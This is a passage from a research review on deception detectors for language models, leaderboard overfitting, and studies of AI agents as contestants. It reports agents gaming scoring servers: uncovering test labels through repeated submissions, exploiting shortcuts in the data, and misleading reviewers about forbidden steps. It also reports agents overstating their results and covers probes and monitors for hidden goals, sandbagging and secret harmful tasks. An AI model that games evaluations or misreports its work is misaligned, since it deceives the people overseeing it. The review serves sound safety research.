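| Baseline, self-evaluation | black-box | 0.503 | 0.524 | 0.502 | 0.498 |
| EleutherAI | black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.901 | 0.763 |
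| Baseline, mean probe | white-box | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.565 | 0.511 |
| Baseline, follow-up probe | white-box | 0.740 | 0.523 | 0.608 | 0.503 |
| Baseline, Did-You-Lie probe | white-box | 0.561 | 0.569 | 0.503 | 0.501 |
| EleutherAI | white-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.833 |

The mean probe averages activations over the whole reply, while a follow-up probe reads activations after a follow-up question about whether the model was being deceptive. The last baseline appears to be Did-You-Lie, a follow-up probe that Cooney and colleagues developed.

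Iris was nearly solved before anyone entered. EleutherAI's final black-box entry improved on the baseline judge's AUROC by only half a point on Iris but by 33 points on Notus, which accounted for 0.165 of the entry's 0.168 gain in mean AUROC. Once the leaderboard ranked by AUROC, strong teams were in effect competing on the 1,200 statements of Notus. SAIN's lead must also come largely from Notus, because even with a perfect score on Iris it would need about 0.94 on Notus to average 0.97.

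Teams had more room to improve on Iris under balanced accuracy, because the judge's threshold was poorly placed. The problem is clearer with the mean probe, which had an AUROC of 0.950 but a balanced accuracy of 0.635 on the Qwen transcripts in Iris. Teams had a reason to fix such thresholds for the first three weeks, but after the metric changed, they could ignore them without dropping in the rankings.

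The apparent benefit of white-box access, which was the organisers' main question, also depends on the metric. EleutherAI's white-box entry beat its black-box entry by about two points of AUROC but by nearly six points of balanced accuracy. SAIN's white-box entry also led its black-box entry by about two points of AUROC. Neither comparison isolates the value of access to model internals, because a team can improve its prompts or its threshold in only one track.

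### How the leading entries worked

EleutherAI's four-pass judge did so well that a separate white-box method seemed pointless to the team. Its white-box entry was the same judge with two additions. The first prompts the suspect model to audit its own conversation as if it were someone else's, with a yes-or-no question about whether the final reply was accurate and honest. The detector compares the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" and gives the result the same weight as the judge's score. The second is a linear probe, which the detector uses only if the transcript includes tool use and the judge finds no factual claims to check.

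How self-evaluation is framed seems to matter. The organisers' self-evaluation baseline performed at chance, but EleutherAI found that Qwen 3.5 27B judged its own conversations well when they were presented as another model's. This approach did not carry over to Gemma or Nemotron.

SAIN used a fine-tuned judge, extensive prompting and a single pass through the model for each statement. It fine-tuned the judge by distillation, which usually means training a model to imitate the output of a stronger or slower one. The detector ran in about 15 of the permitted 30 minutes. EleutherAI learned this from SAIN after the contest and gives few other details, so its account doesn't show which part of the method produced the lead.

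Team JSR took a more unusual approach in the white-box track. Its probe read the small trusted judge's activations, rather than the suspect model's, as the judge processed the transcript. Such a probe can detect signs of a false or evasive answer in the text, but it cannot directly measure what the suspect model believes.

EleutherAI suspects that most strong white-box entries were black-box methods with some internal signal added. That would fit the high black-box scores, but EleutherAI is guessing, since it had almost no contact with rival teams during the contest.

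### How much one team could have overfitted

Two researchers at EleutherAI built and tested about 290 detector modules in roughly a month. Coding agents wrote much of the code and ran many of the experiments in parallel. The researchers pursued two separate lines of work to avoid settling on one approach too early, and shared useful results between them. They submitted the better detector to the leaderboard, where its score became the highest.

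The number 290 overstates how much the team could learn about the hidden labels. Most of the testing took place on EleutherAI's own collection of datasets, and only modules that reached the leaderboard could reveal anything about Iris or Notus. The limit of one submission every 30 minutes allowed 48 a day, or almost 1,500 in 31 days if no other limit applied. EleutherAI made 26 in the first two weeks, a small fraction of that.

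With 26 submissions, luck can explain only a little of EleutherAI's early 11-point rise in black-box balanced accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.82. If 26 unrelated detectors each had a true accuracy of 82%, the best would score about one and a half points above that on average on 2,400 statements. The best of 26 versions of one detector would exceed it by less. Even the majority vote over random guesses would gain only about 2.4 points from 26 overall scores. Most of the rise must therefore reflect a better detector, at least for lies like those on the leaderboard.

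More detailed feedback raises these limits. EleutherAI describes probes that did well on development data but no better than chance on a particular leaderboard dataset, so contestants evidently saw more than one overall average. A contestant who received a separate score for each of the six combinations could run the majority vote on each one's 400 statements. After 26 submissions, the gain over guessing would be almost six points instead of 2.4. Nothing suggests that EleutherAI did this.

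EleutherAI says it used most submissions to test hypotheses that it had written down in advance. Preregistration makes it harder to present a chance result as expected, but it does not prevent adaptive overfitting. The team also updated its leading method whenever it learned something from a score, so later entries depended on earlier results. Acharya and Suresh showed that even a plan that fixes every submission in advance can overfit if the final entry combines the results.

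EleutherAI found the scores less useful for choosing between methods near the top of the leaderboard. Two entries might differ by a few thousandths of AUROC but behave very differently on a kind of lie that was new to both. Sampling error supports this view, since a few thousandths is no more than the standard error of a single score. Comparisons between two versions of one detector are more precise because the versions share most of their errors, but they still cover only the lies in Iris and Notus.

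The team responded by assembling a test battery of 28 datasets and 6,168 statements and giving more weight to robustness than to further small gains on the leaderboard. The hidden final test gave it a reason to do so, but the weekly prizes were an incentive to pursue those gains, because they rewarded leaderboard position alone. Few teams submitted in the first two weeks, so the prizes don't seem to have attracted many, and the record does not show whether they led anyone to tune more heavily.

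### The last-day push

The scores give only weak evidence of overfitting, even though the lead changed after a burst of small improvements on the final day, which is a typical sign of it. SAIN finished about two and a half points of AUROC ahead of EleutherAI in both tracks. Even if SAIN had used all 48 possible submissions on the final day and their errors had been independent, picking the best would have inflated its score by about one point. The inflation would be much smaller if the submissions were versions of a single detector.

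Each small change could still have suited Iris and Notus in particular. A prompt that lists the evasions common in Notus may catch many lies there but few elsewhere, and it would pass any test on new statements from the same source. A larger leaderboard sample would not reveal this failure to generalise to new kinds of lie.

There are also harmless explanations. EleutherAI thinks that rivals may have held back strong entries or struggled to get started, or that it was lucky to find a good method early. A team that developed its detector on its own data and submitted late would have had less chance to overfit than one that submitted all month. SAIN's submission log could show whether its final entry was developed using leaderboard feedback or was nearly finished when first submitted.

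### The held-out results

EleutherAI wrote its account before the organisers announced the final places. The organisers have since published held-out results for 30 entries, and Al Zami and colleagues compared their own detectors with those results. The ten final datasets contained between 154 and 400 statements each. Al Zami and colleagues could run their detectors on only eight of the ten because they lacked access to the fine-tuned models behind the other two. The top white-box entry had a mean AUROC of 0.868 over those eight datasets.

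That is ten points below the top white-box leaderboard score of roughly 0.97. The difference does not measure an adaptivity gap, because the two scores may belong to different detectors and the data differed in kind. Al Zami and colleagues do not name the team behind the top entry. Of the 23 development datasets that EleutherAI lists, 21 contain short factual falsehoods and two contain comic ones. The final datasets included models with hidden goals, models that invented citations, and Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which players bluff about their roles.

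The best white-box score on each dataset ranged from 0.610, on the game Blood on the Clocktower, to 0.992. The game was so hard that luck could match its best score. When Al Zami and colleagues scored its transcripts along random directions in a model's activations, about one in forty reached an AUROC of 0.625 or more. Since the top entry scored at most 0.610 on the game, it must have averaged at least 0.905 on the other seven datasets. The game thus accounts for about four of the ten points.

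The entry that won the white-box track on the held-out data scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. EleutherAI's detector included a similar signal, but that is not enough to conclude that EleutherAI submitted the winning entry.

Al Zami and colleagues trained a simple probe, without using the leaderboard, on pairs of statements that a model made under honest and deceptive instructions. It averaged 0.784 on the eight datasets, which would have placed it fifth among the 30 entries. Its high rank could mean that many teams had tuned their detectors too closely to Iris and Notus, or that those detectors were weak from the start. The published scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations because they do not show how well an entry did before the final test.

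Al Zami and colleagues chose their main detector, and how they would run it, before they read any of the test data. It averaged only 0.657 and would have come 16th. Like the contest's starter kit, their main test left out the suspect model's written reasoning. When they kept the reasoning in, the same detector would have come seventh, and one of its two components, used alone, would have come third. If they had picked their best variant after seeing the results, they could have reported third place instead of 16th.

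The final ranking was also noisy. Al Zami and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 13th to 20th for their detector, which placed 16th. Three of the ten datasets had only 26, 30 and 34 lies, yet each counted as much towards the average as a dataset with 200 lies. With 26 lies and 146 honest statements, an AUROC of 0.886 has a standard error of more than 0.04.

A technical problem further complicates the white-box results. The organisers corrected their starter kit on 22 July, and it is unclear whether the official runs on the Qwen variants applied the adapters. If they did not, a white-box detector would have read the original model's activations as it processed text written by a fine-tuned variant. A detector that relied on internal changes from the fine-tuning could then have lost accuracy for reasons unrelated to its design.

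### Data that would reveal the gap

To separate adaptation from distribution shift, the organisers would need to score each frozen entry on unused statements from the same sources as Iris and Notus, as well as on the ten final datasets. The drop from an entry's closing leaderboard score to its score on the unused statements would estimate the adaptivity gap.

Team JSR published its finished probe with a SHA-256 hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The organisers can use the hash to confirm that they are scoring the detector the team submitted, but it does not show how many other probes the team tried first.

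If the organisers had no unused statements from the original sources, they could instead compare contestants' entries with detectors that nobody had tuned on the leaderboard. If they ran the probe from Al Zami and colleagues on Iris and Notus, any systematic fall in its score between those datasets and the final ones would be due to the data alone. A much larger fall among contestants' entries would suggest overfitting. The baseline judge would be a poor comparison because it was already close to chance on Notus and had little room to fall.

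Submission logs would also help, especially if they included each entry's verdict on every statement. Researchers could use them to check whether teams that submitted more often lost more accuracy, and how many mistakes successive entries shared. Cadenza Labs planned to co-author a report on the contest with the dataset teams, which would be a natural place to publish this analysis.

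## Experiments in which AI agents are the contestants

Coding agents ran many of EleutherAI's experiments for Aletheia's Quest, while two researchers set the direction. When an agent also chooses the experiments and what to submit, the agent itself adapts to the leaderboard. Several research groups have studied such agents on tasks with hidden test data. None of the tasks was to build a lie detector, but the agents worked much as contestants do, trying something, reading a score and trying again.

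The results mix three effects: selection bias from picking the best of many scores, adaptation to noise in those scores, and deliberate exploitation, in which an agent tries to raise its score without solving the task.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described an experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. AI agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, a teacher model with half a billion parameters labeled which of two chat replies was better, and a student model with four billion parameters had to learn to judge replies from those labels.

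The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on true labels − teacher's accuracy).

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it does as well as a student trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. Each percentage point of accuracy then adds 0.05 to the PGR, so a small chance gain on the test set can look like substantial progress.

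Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in separate sandboxes and shared findings and code. They had no access to the test labels, but they could send predictions to a remote server as often as they liked and get back the PGR. After five days and about 800 agent-hours, which cost roughly $18,000, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

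The 0.97 is a leaderboard score, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring had in effect turned their test set into a validation set. Luck is still unlikely to explain most of the improvement. In the example above, luck would have to account for nearly 15 points of accuracy, and five other methods that the agents found scored between 0.62 and 0.93.

Each agent started from a different, loosely worded research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made slower progress. This variety has a drawback for contest organisers. Mania and colleagues showed that similar entries limit selection bias, so a team that spreads its agents over unrelated methods removes some of that protection.

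### Scores without solutions

Some agents found patterns in the data that made the teacher unnecessary. On a set of maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and had the student choose it. On coding problems, agents grouped the solutions by which model had written them and worked out which groups were more often right. They also ran the code against tests and got the answers from the results.

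Other tricks relied on the scoring server. One agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the highest test score and used it to train the next generation, so that lucky matches with the test labels could build up. Agents also changed their answers one at a time on the five test examples they were least sure of, and used each change in score to learn the label.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The agents' logs were stored outside the sandboxes, and people could read the submitted methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the company detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the task. Neither account gives the number of disqualified entries or estimates how many the checks missed.

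Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions did little to stop the gaming unless the cap was very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and went back to the same tricks. The researchers give no counts for different caps, so ten is only a rough guide, but it is far below the limit in Aletheia's Quest.

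A submission cap limits how many labels an agent can uncover one at a time, but it works less well against an agent that has spotted a shortcut in the data, because that agent needs only one submission to confirm it.

### From the leaderboard to other tasks

Wen and colleagues applied two methods that the agents had found on the chat data to the maths and coding tasks, changing only the settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding. It relied on the student's own guesses before training, which were much weaker for code.

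A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, improved the held-out score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues, the method used had earlier scored 0.78, so the trial did not directly test the 0.97 result. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* nevertheless reported the trial as a failure of the winning method, and Anthropic's summary also calls the method the most effective one. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the production model, because they only asked it to choose between two replies with a single token.

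Both results show that a method's success can depend heavily on the models and data on which an agent developed it. Neither measures an adaptivity gap, because the task or the models changed as well as the test data. Test data from a different source does not always reveal this dependence. On maths and coding, methods that relied on shortcuts also did well on the out-of-distribution test sets, because the same shortcuts worked there.

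### Ten alignment failures, with more safeguards

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a follow-up that made gaming harder. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to train one of ten failures, such as sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks or deception, out of a small model. In the deception task, the agents tried to stop the model from stating things it knew to be false when a user pressured it, rather than to detect its lies.

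A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the method brings no improvement on any one of them. The agents never saw the test examples. They submitted trained models, which a separate program evaluated, so they could not uncover a label by changing one answer. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code for every method before it ran and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.

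The best deception method closed 82% of the gap. Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several runs, compared with 20% for six proposals from experienced safety researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues note that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

They then had a monitor search the transcripts of 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, for cheating, and confirmed it in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step, with some attempts falling into more than one of these groups. Only one of the 39, a lucky re-run of a method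 that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

The true rate may be higher, since the monitor relied partly on agents writing down what they were doing, and Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The comparison with people also depends on what counts as cheating, because most of the 39 cases involved re-running an entry in the hope of a luckier result, which a human contestant might not regard as cheating.

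The best methods generalised. For all ten failures, the method that led the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Methods were then chosen from the top of the leaderboard by their scores on that benchmark. These beat the untrained model in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These comparisons show that the improvements were real, but not that their measured size was accurate, because beating an untrained model is much easier than closing 82% of the gap on new data.

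Having several benchmarks seems to have helped methods generalise. One team optimised for a single benchmark of prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model processes), and its best method closed 71% of the gap there. On other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one, widened it by 12% on another, and did well on a third. Three teams that each optimised for a single jailbreak benchmark also made clear gains on it, but their winning methods had almost no effect on average across three benchmarks the teams had not seen.

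The top ranks of the deception leaderboard also did not reliably show which method was best. Chen and colleagues tested four methods from different ranks in the simulated conversations and scored dishonesty from 1 to 10. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The difference between the last two was well within the error, so moving from the middle to first place brought no measurable benefit outside the benchmarks. However, four methods are too few to show where further leaderboard gains stop helping, and the small models may have reached their limit.

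### Entries chosen by validation and by test

Machine-learning contests allow a more direct measurement. *MLE-bench* (2024) collects 75 past Kaggle competitions. Agents work on them offline, and evaluators compare their entries with the human leaderboard. An agent usually produces many candidate entries, picks one by its score on validation data taken from the training set, and never learns the test scores. Researchers then compare the chosen entry with the candidate that did best on the test.

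If v_i and t_i are the validation and test scores of candidate i, and s is the candidate with the highest validation score, this selection gap is

max over i of t_i − t_s.

The selection gap differs from the adaptivity gap, which compares v_s with the score that candidate s would get on new data. The selection gap is positive even if nobody has overfitted, because the candidate with the highest test score is partly lucky too. If a hundred detectors were all 85% accurate and the test had 400 statements, the selection gap would average about 4.5 points.

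According to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), experiments in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing by test score would raise the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. That is more than the 8.1-point improvement, from 39.6% to 47.7%, that Toledo and colleagues achieved with their best agent design.

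*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) measured the gap for several ways of organising 24 hours of work. Scores are percentiles on the human leaderboard.

| How the agent worked | Chosen by validation | Chosen by test | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Each attempt revises the latest one | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
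| Each attempt revises the best so far | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Attempts balance promising and little-tried options | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

The gap was largest for independent attempts, which could not adapt to each other's scores. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the scores were hard to compare because each attempt set aside its own validation data. In a 12-hour experiment, giving all attempts a common starting point with the same validation method reduced the gap from 5.4 to 2.0. However, the best test result was lower, and the chosen entries were no better.

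Running three agents in parallel had a similar drawback. It produced better candidates, but validation did not reliably identify them. The best test score among the candidates rose from 69.3 to 71.8, but the score of the candidate chosen by validation rose only from 66.5 to 67.8.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested whether agents overfit when the validation data stay fixed. They hid the labels of one tenth of the training data and showed the agents only their scores on it. They set aside another tenth to choose the final entry. With this setup, the average percentile rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72. When the agents instead designed their own validation and reported their own scores, the average stayed at about 56.

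Choosing the final entry using the unused tenth of the data worked hardly better than choosing it using the tenth that had guided the search. If the agents had adapted heavily to the tenth that guided the search, the unused tenth should have produced clearly better choices. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy, inconsistent evaluation caused most of what earlier work called overfitting. They expect that true overfitting could still appear as agents get more computing power.

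When the best of many saved versions of a program is selected by its score, much of its apparent advantage can be luck. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, had coding agents write game-playing programs and saved every version. In a dungeon game, the best saved version typically beat the final one by 0.05 on the game's scoring scale. When they chose the best version on half of the test games and scored it on the other half, the advantage fell to 0.01.

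Agents' own reports were less reliable. In 18 of 21 cases, the agent's final claim was higher than its program's result on unseen games. Most sessions ended without the finished program being tested on a game the agent had not already used. When Huang and Xiao supplied new test games partway through, the finished programs' success rate rose by 12.4 points. Nine of the twelve pairs of sessions finished, and all nine showed an improvement.

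Bertran and colleagues kept feedback to a minimum and found little overfitting. Their Claude agents searched for good models on eight datasets, sometimes for several hundred rounds, and scores on validation and held-out data stayed close. The agents did as well or slightly better when they learned only whether each entry had beaten the previous best. On five classification tasks with this feedback, the two scores differed by at most 1.9 points.

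The results changed when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Several of these tests also used smaller validation sets or wrong labels that rewarded memorisation, so the instructions alone may not explain the change.

A fresh agent given a short description of the method and no validation data could not reproduce these inflated results. Using failure to reproduce a result as a test for overfitting flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and only 6 of the other 64. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), a study of agents that design training data, also found steady gains on the benchmarks used during research but uneven gains on held-out benchmarks.

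### Which effects carry over to lie detection

Selection bias affects detector contests in the same way, though it grows only slowly with extra entries. Agents increase the number of private experiments far more than the number of submissions. Much of the inflation may therefore appear in the results a team reports on its own development data.

Re-running an entry in the hope of a higher score works only if the score is partly random. A fixed probe gets the same result every time on the same statements, but a judge model that samples its answers may get different results. A probe retrained with a new random seed is in effect a new entry.

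It is harder to predict how much agents would adapt to noise. The validation sets in the study by Bertran and colleagues had at least 5,000 examples, except in the tests designed to cause overfitting. Their general bound on the error at the seventh improvement in 50 submissions is 4.7 points with 5,000 examples and about 17 points with 400. A majority vote over random guesses could gain about eight points from 50 submissions on a 400-example test, while honest agents might gain almost nothing from noise. The experiments do not show where in that range a team of agents building lie detectors would fall.

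Deliberate exploitation applies most directly to lie detection, which also has two labels that a leaderboard can reveal through small changes in the score. Uncovering five labels would raise a detector's accuracy on 400 statements by only about 0.6 percentage points if it had been wrong on about half of them. An agent that kept uncovering labels for a month could raise accuracy much more, and its team might not know unless someone read the submitted code and the agent's logs.

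Shortcuts in the data may be a bigger problem. If the lies in a dataset come from one fine-tuned model and the honest answers from another, an agent can score well by recognising which model wrote a reply, as agents did with the coding solutions. If nearly all the lies are factually false and the honest answers true, a fact-checker will score well without measuring what the suspect model believes. A fresh agent could reproduce either strategy from a one-sentence description, so its success would not reveal that the strategy relies on a shortcut.

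## Tests of detectors on data they were not tuned to

Testing a detector on data from a different source can reveal that it relies on a shortcut. Scores nearly always fall in these tests, which may be due partly to adaptive overfitting, partly to distribution shift and partly to faulty labels. Most studies of lie detectors had no leaderboard to overfit, yet the detectors' scores often fell by 20 points or more.

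### Contests with a different final test

The Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook and several partners ran from December 2019 to March 2020, is an early case. Its 2,114 participants submitted 35,109 models to detect AI-altered videos. *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (Meta, 2020) reports that the best model on the public test set had an accuracy of 82.56%. On the hidden set that decided the prizes, no model reached 70%, and the winner scored 65.18%. A second notice of the results (Meta, 2020) gives the winner's figure as average precision, a different metric, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

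The organisers deliberately made the two sets different. The public set contained ten-second clips filmed for the contest, while half of the hidden set came from the internet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Identifying 'deepfakes' remains major challenge in cyberspace*. The organisers also distorted the hidden videos in ways they had not used on the public ones. Accuracy probably fell on both halves of the hidden set, because a model that still got 82.56% of the contest's own videos right would average 65% only if it got fewer than half of the internet videos right.

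Luck can explain only a small part of a 17-point difference. If the public set had contained only 1,000 videos, and all 35,109 models had been equally accurate with independent errors, luck would have raised the top score by about five points. Real entries share many errors, which reduces this bias. Participants made only 17 submissions each on average, so most had little chance to adapt to the public set, though the leading teams may have made many more.

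The five winners had ranked 4th, 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public leaderboard. Meta calls this a significant change in the ranking. Fortune (2020) reported that entries with high public scores also tended to do best on the hidden set, and that Facebook's researchers took this as a sign that the methods would work in the real world. Both descriptions fit, because all five winners came from roughly the top 2% of the public ranking. The organisers could have used the public leaderboard for a shortlist, but it would have given them the wrong winner and far too high an accuracy.

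Contests on human lies have a different problem, because the scores are close to chance to begin with. *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 21 teams trained detectors on video of courtroom testimony and laboratory experiments. The first stage tested them on a talk-show bluffing game, and the final stage on clips from other sources. The winner's final accuracy was 62.4%, compared with about 54% for people. Each of the three published accuracies matches a whole number of correct answers out of 599, so the final test apparently had 599 clips. The standard error would then be two points, the same as the winner's lead over the runner-up.

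Lin and colleagues give no first-stage scores for these teams, so nobody can calculate how far their scores fell. Another entrant's paper, *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2025), reports first-stage accuracies of 58% to 63%. Each accuracy corresponds to a whole number of clips out of 101, so the paper's three improvements over the baseline were one, three and eight clips.

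*SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 71.35% for the winner of the second edition and 57.62% for the runner-up. But the runner-up's F1 score, which combines the share of lies it caught with the share of clips it labelled as lies that really were lies, was only 7.69%. Together, the two figures imply that the lies it caught made up less than 2% of the test set. It probably labelled almost every clip truthful, so its accuracy is little evidence of its ability to detect lies.

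### Apollo's probes and Liars' Bench

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the probes that most later studies use as a comparison. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on the team's own test sets. In the simple training data, a model received a prompt to be honest or deceptive, followed by part of a factual statement. The probe learned to distinguish the activations produced under the two prompts at a single layer.

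Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published later that year, tested such probes on many kinds of prompted and trained lies. In many settings, the probes had balanced accuracy near chance, as did an older detector that classifies the pattern of the suspect model's answers to a fixed list of unrelated yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic also found that Apollo-style probes did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

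Picking the best of several probes cannot produce scores as high as Apollo's. On a balanced test of 400 statements, the best of fifty probes that guess at random would have an AUROC of about 0.57. Apollo's probes must have detected a real signal in the data their developers used, and that signal was missing or different in much of Liars' Bench.

Wrong labels may also have lowered scores in one part of Liars' Bench, where models answer multiple-choice questions on dangerous subjects under pressure. Cooney and colleagues used a model that does not refuse such questions to check the answers marked as correct in the Llama 3.3 70B transcripts. It disagreed with the labels of 13% of the honest samples and 34% of the lies. It also classified about three in ten questions in the underlying question set as having a wrong, ambiguous or missing answer.

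The effect of such errors is easy to calculate if they have nothing to do with the detector's scores. Let a be the share of lie labels that should be honest, and b the share of honest labels that should be lies. Then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5),

and the same formula holds for balanced accuracy. With a = 0.34 and b = 0.13, a perfect detector would score only 0.765. This is a rough figure, because the checking model makes mistakes too and a wrong answer key does not always reverse the label. But a detector could lose more than 20 points this way without getting any worse.

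### From prompted lies to trained ones

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, built two tests with better evidence of what the models believed. For the first, they prompted each of 31 models to lie about trivia questions it had answered correctly without pressure. This test has about 5,000 samples, with 64 prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty. Detectors generally did better on more capable models.

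The second test used 13 model organisms of seven types. For example, one type secretly performs badly on maths questions in English, and another acts on a belief about the user's gender but denies having it. The organisms describe their hidden behaviour in their reasoning, and the researchers kept only lies where this was visible. The table gives median scores on the two tests, and the prompted scores come from the same base models. Did-You-Lie is a probe trained on the model's answer when it is asked whether it lied.

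| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Adaptive overfitting is unlikely to explain the loss. Cooney and colleagues tuned the detectors on 3,000 separate samples with different questions and prompts, so the prompted scores should have little selection bias. Part of the loss comes from the alarm threshold, since the Apollo probe still scored lies above honest answers fairly often, but lies rarely scored above the threshold.

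To find the cause of the remaining losses, the researchers put the gender secret in an ordinary model's prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on it. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were again near chance in balanced accuracy, so they could not handle this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop. Detectors with similar losses can therefore fail for different reasons.

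A judge model that read the organisms' reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage there because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. On the prompted lies it scored at least 0.90 for most models, but only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.60 for Gemma 3 27B, neither of which writes out its reasoning before answering.

### Lies of a type left out of training

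A detector might fail on new data because it learned from artificial examples, such as lies that researchers wrote. Hopkins and colleagues tested this by training detectors on lies that models had produced under pressure. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings, including false statements of fact, feigned inability, flattery and false explanations of the model's own reasoning. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types to report whether they had lied, and tested them on the other half.

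The detectors still had a much higher AUROC on familiar types of lie than on unfamiliar ones. On the new types, the fine-tuned detectors were barely better than the same models with a simple prompt. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and adding more types of lie did not help. Detectors transferred better to lies that were superficially similar to those they were trained on. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also worked when models played chess badly on purpose, but one trained on factual lies did not work on roleplay.

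Random labelling errors cannot explain this pattern unless the labels are far worse for the new types than for the familiar ones. By the formula above, an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar types is possible only if a and b add up to at most 0.10, and errors that small would lower the AUROC on the new types only slightly. Systematic errors could explain the pattern. If a model often changes its answer to match the user's without lying, and these changes are labelled as lies, a detector can learn to recognise agreement. It will then score well on flattery and fail elsewhere. In one flattery setting, the label review changed 46% of the labels.

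Hopkins and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the model cannot tell why it gave an answer. In one setting, a star next to a wrong option led the model to choose it, and the model then gave a plausible reason that did not mention the star. If the part of the computation that produces the explanation has no access to the star's effect, the model is inventing a reason rather than hiding one, and training cannot teach it to report the truth. Models did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked about themselves. This result fits that explanation, but it also fits the simpler idea that a model playing a role avoids breaking character.

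### Why the FIBS probes transferred better

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) reported much stronger transfer. Its training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In most of them, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant answers truthfully or falsely. The transcript shows whether the answer is false, so the label does not depend on which model the probe reads. The most flexible probe is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens.

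The probes were tested on agents with a secret harmful task alongside their normal work. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two simulated work environments, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions. The comparison slightly favours the probes because they read the activations of an agent whose instructions include the secret task, while the text monitors are not given those instructions. But detecting the instructions would not be enough, because for the largest Qwen agent, about a third of the negative examples came from the same episodes as the attacks, before the attack began, and so had the same instructions.

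Selection may have contributed to the one-point lead in the first environment and the smaller lead in the second. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried three follow-up questions and used a more specific one in the second environment because vaguer questions had caused false positives there. On Qwen models with nine billion parameters or more, the choice of question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.06 in the first environment. Hollinsworth and colleagues also report the best of four probe designs. Such selection could change which type of monitor scores higher, but it could not turn a useless probe into one with an AUROC of 0.98.

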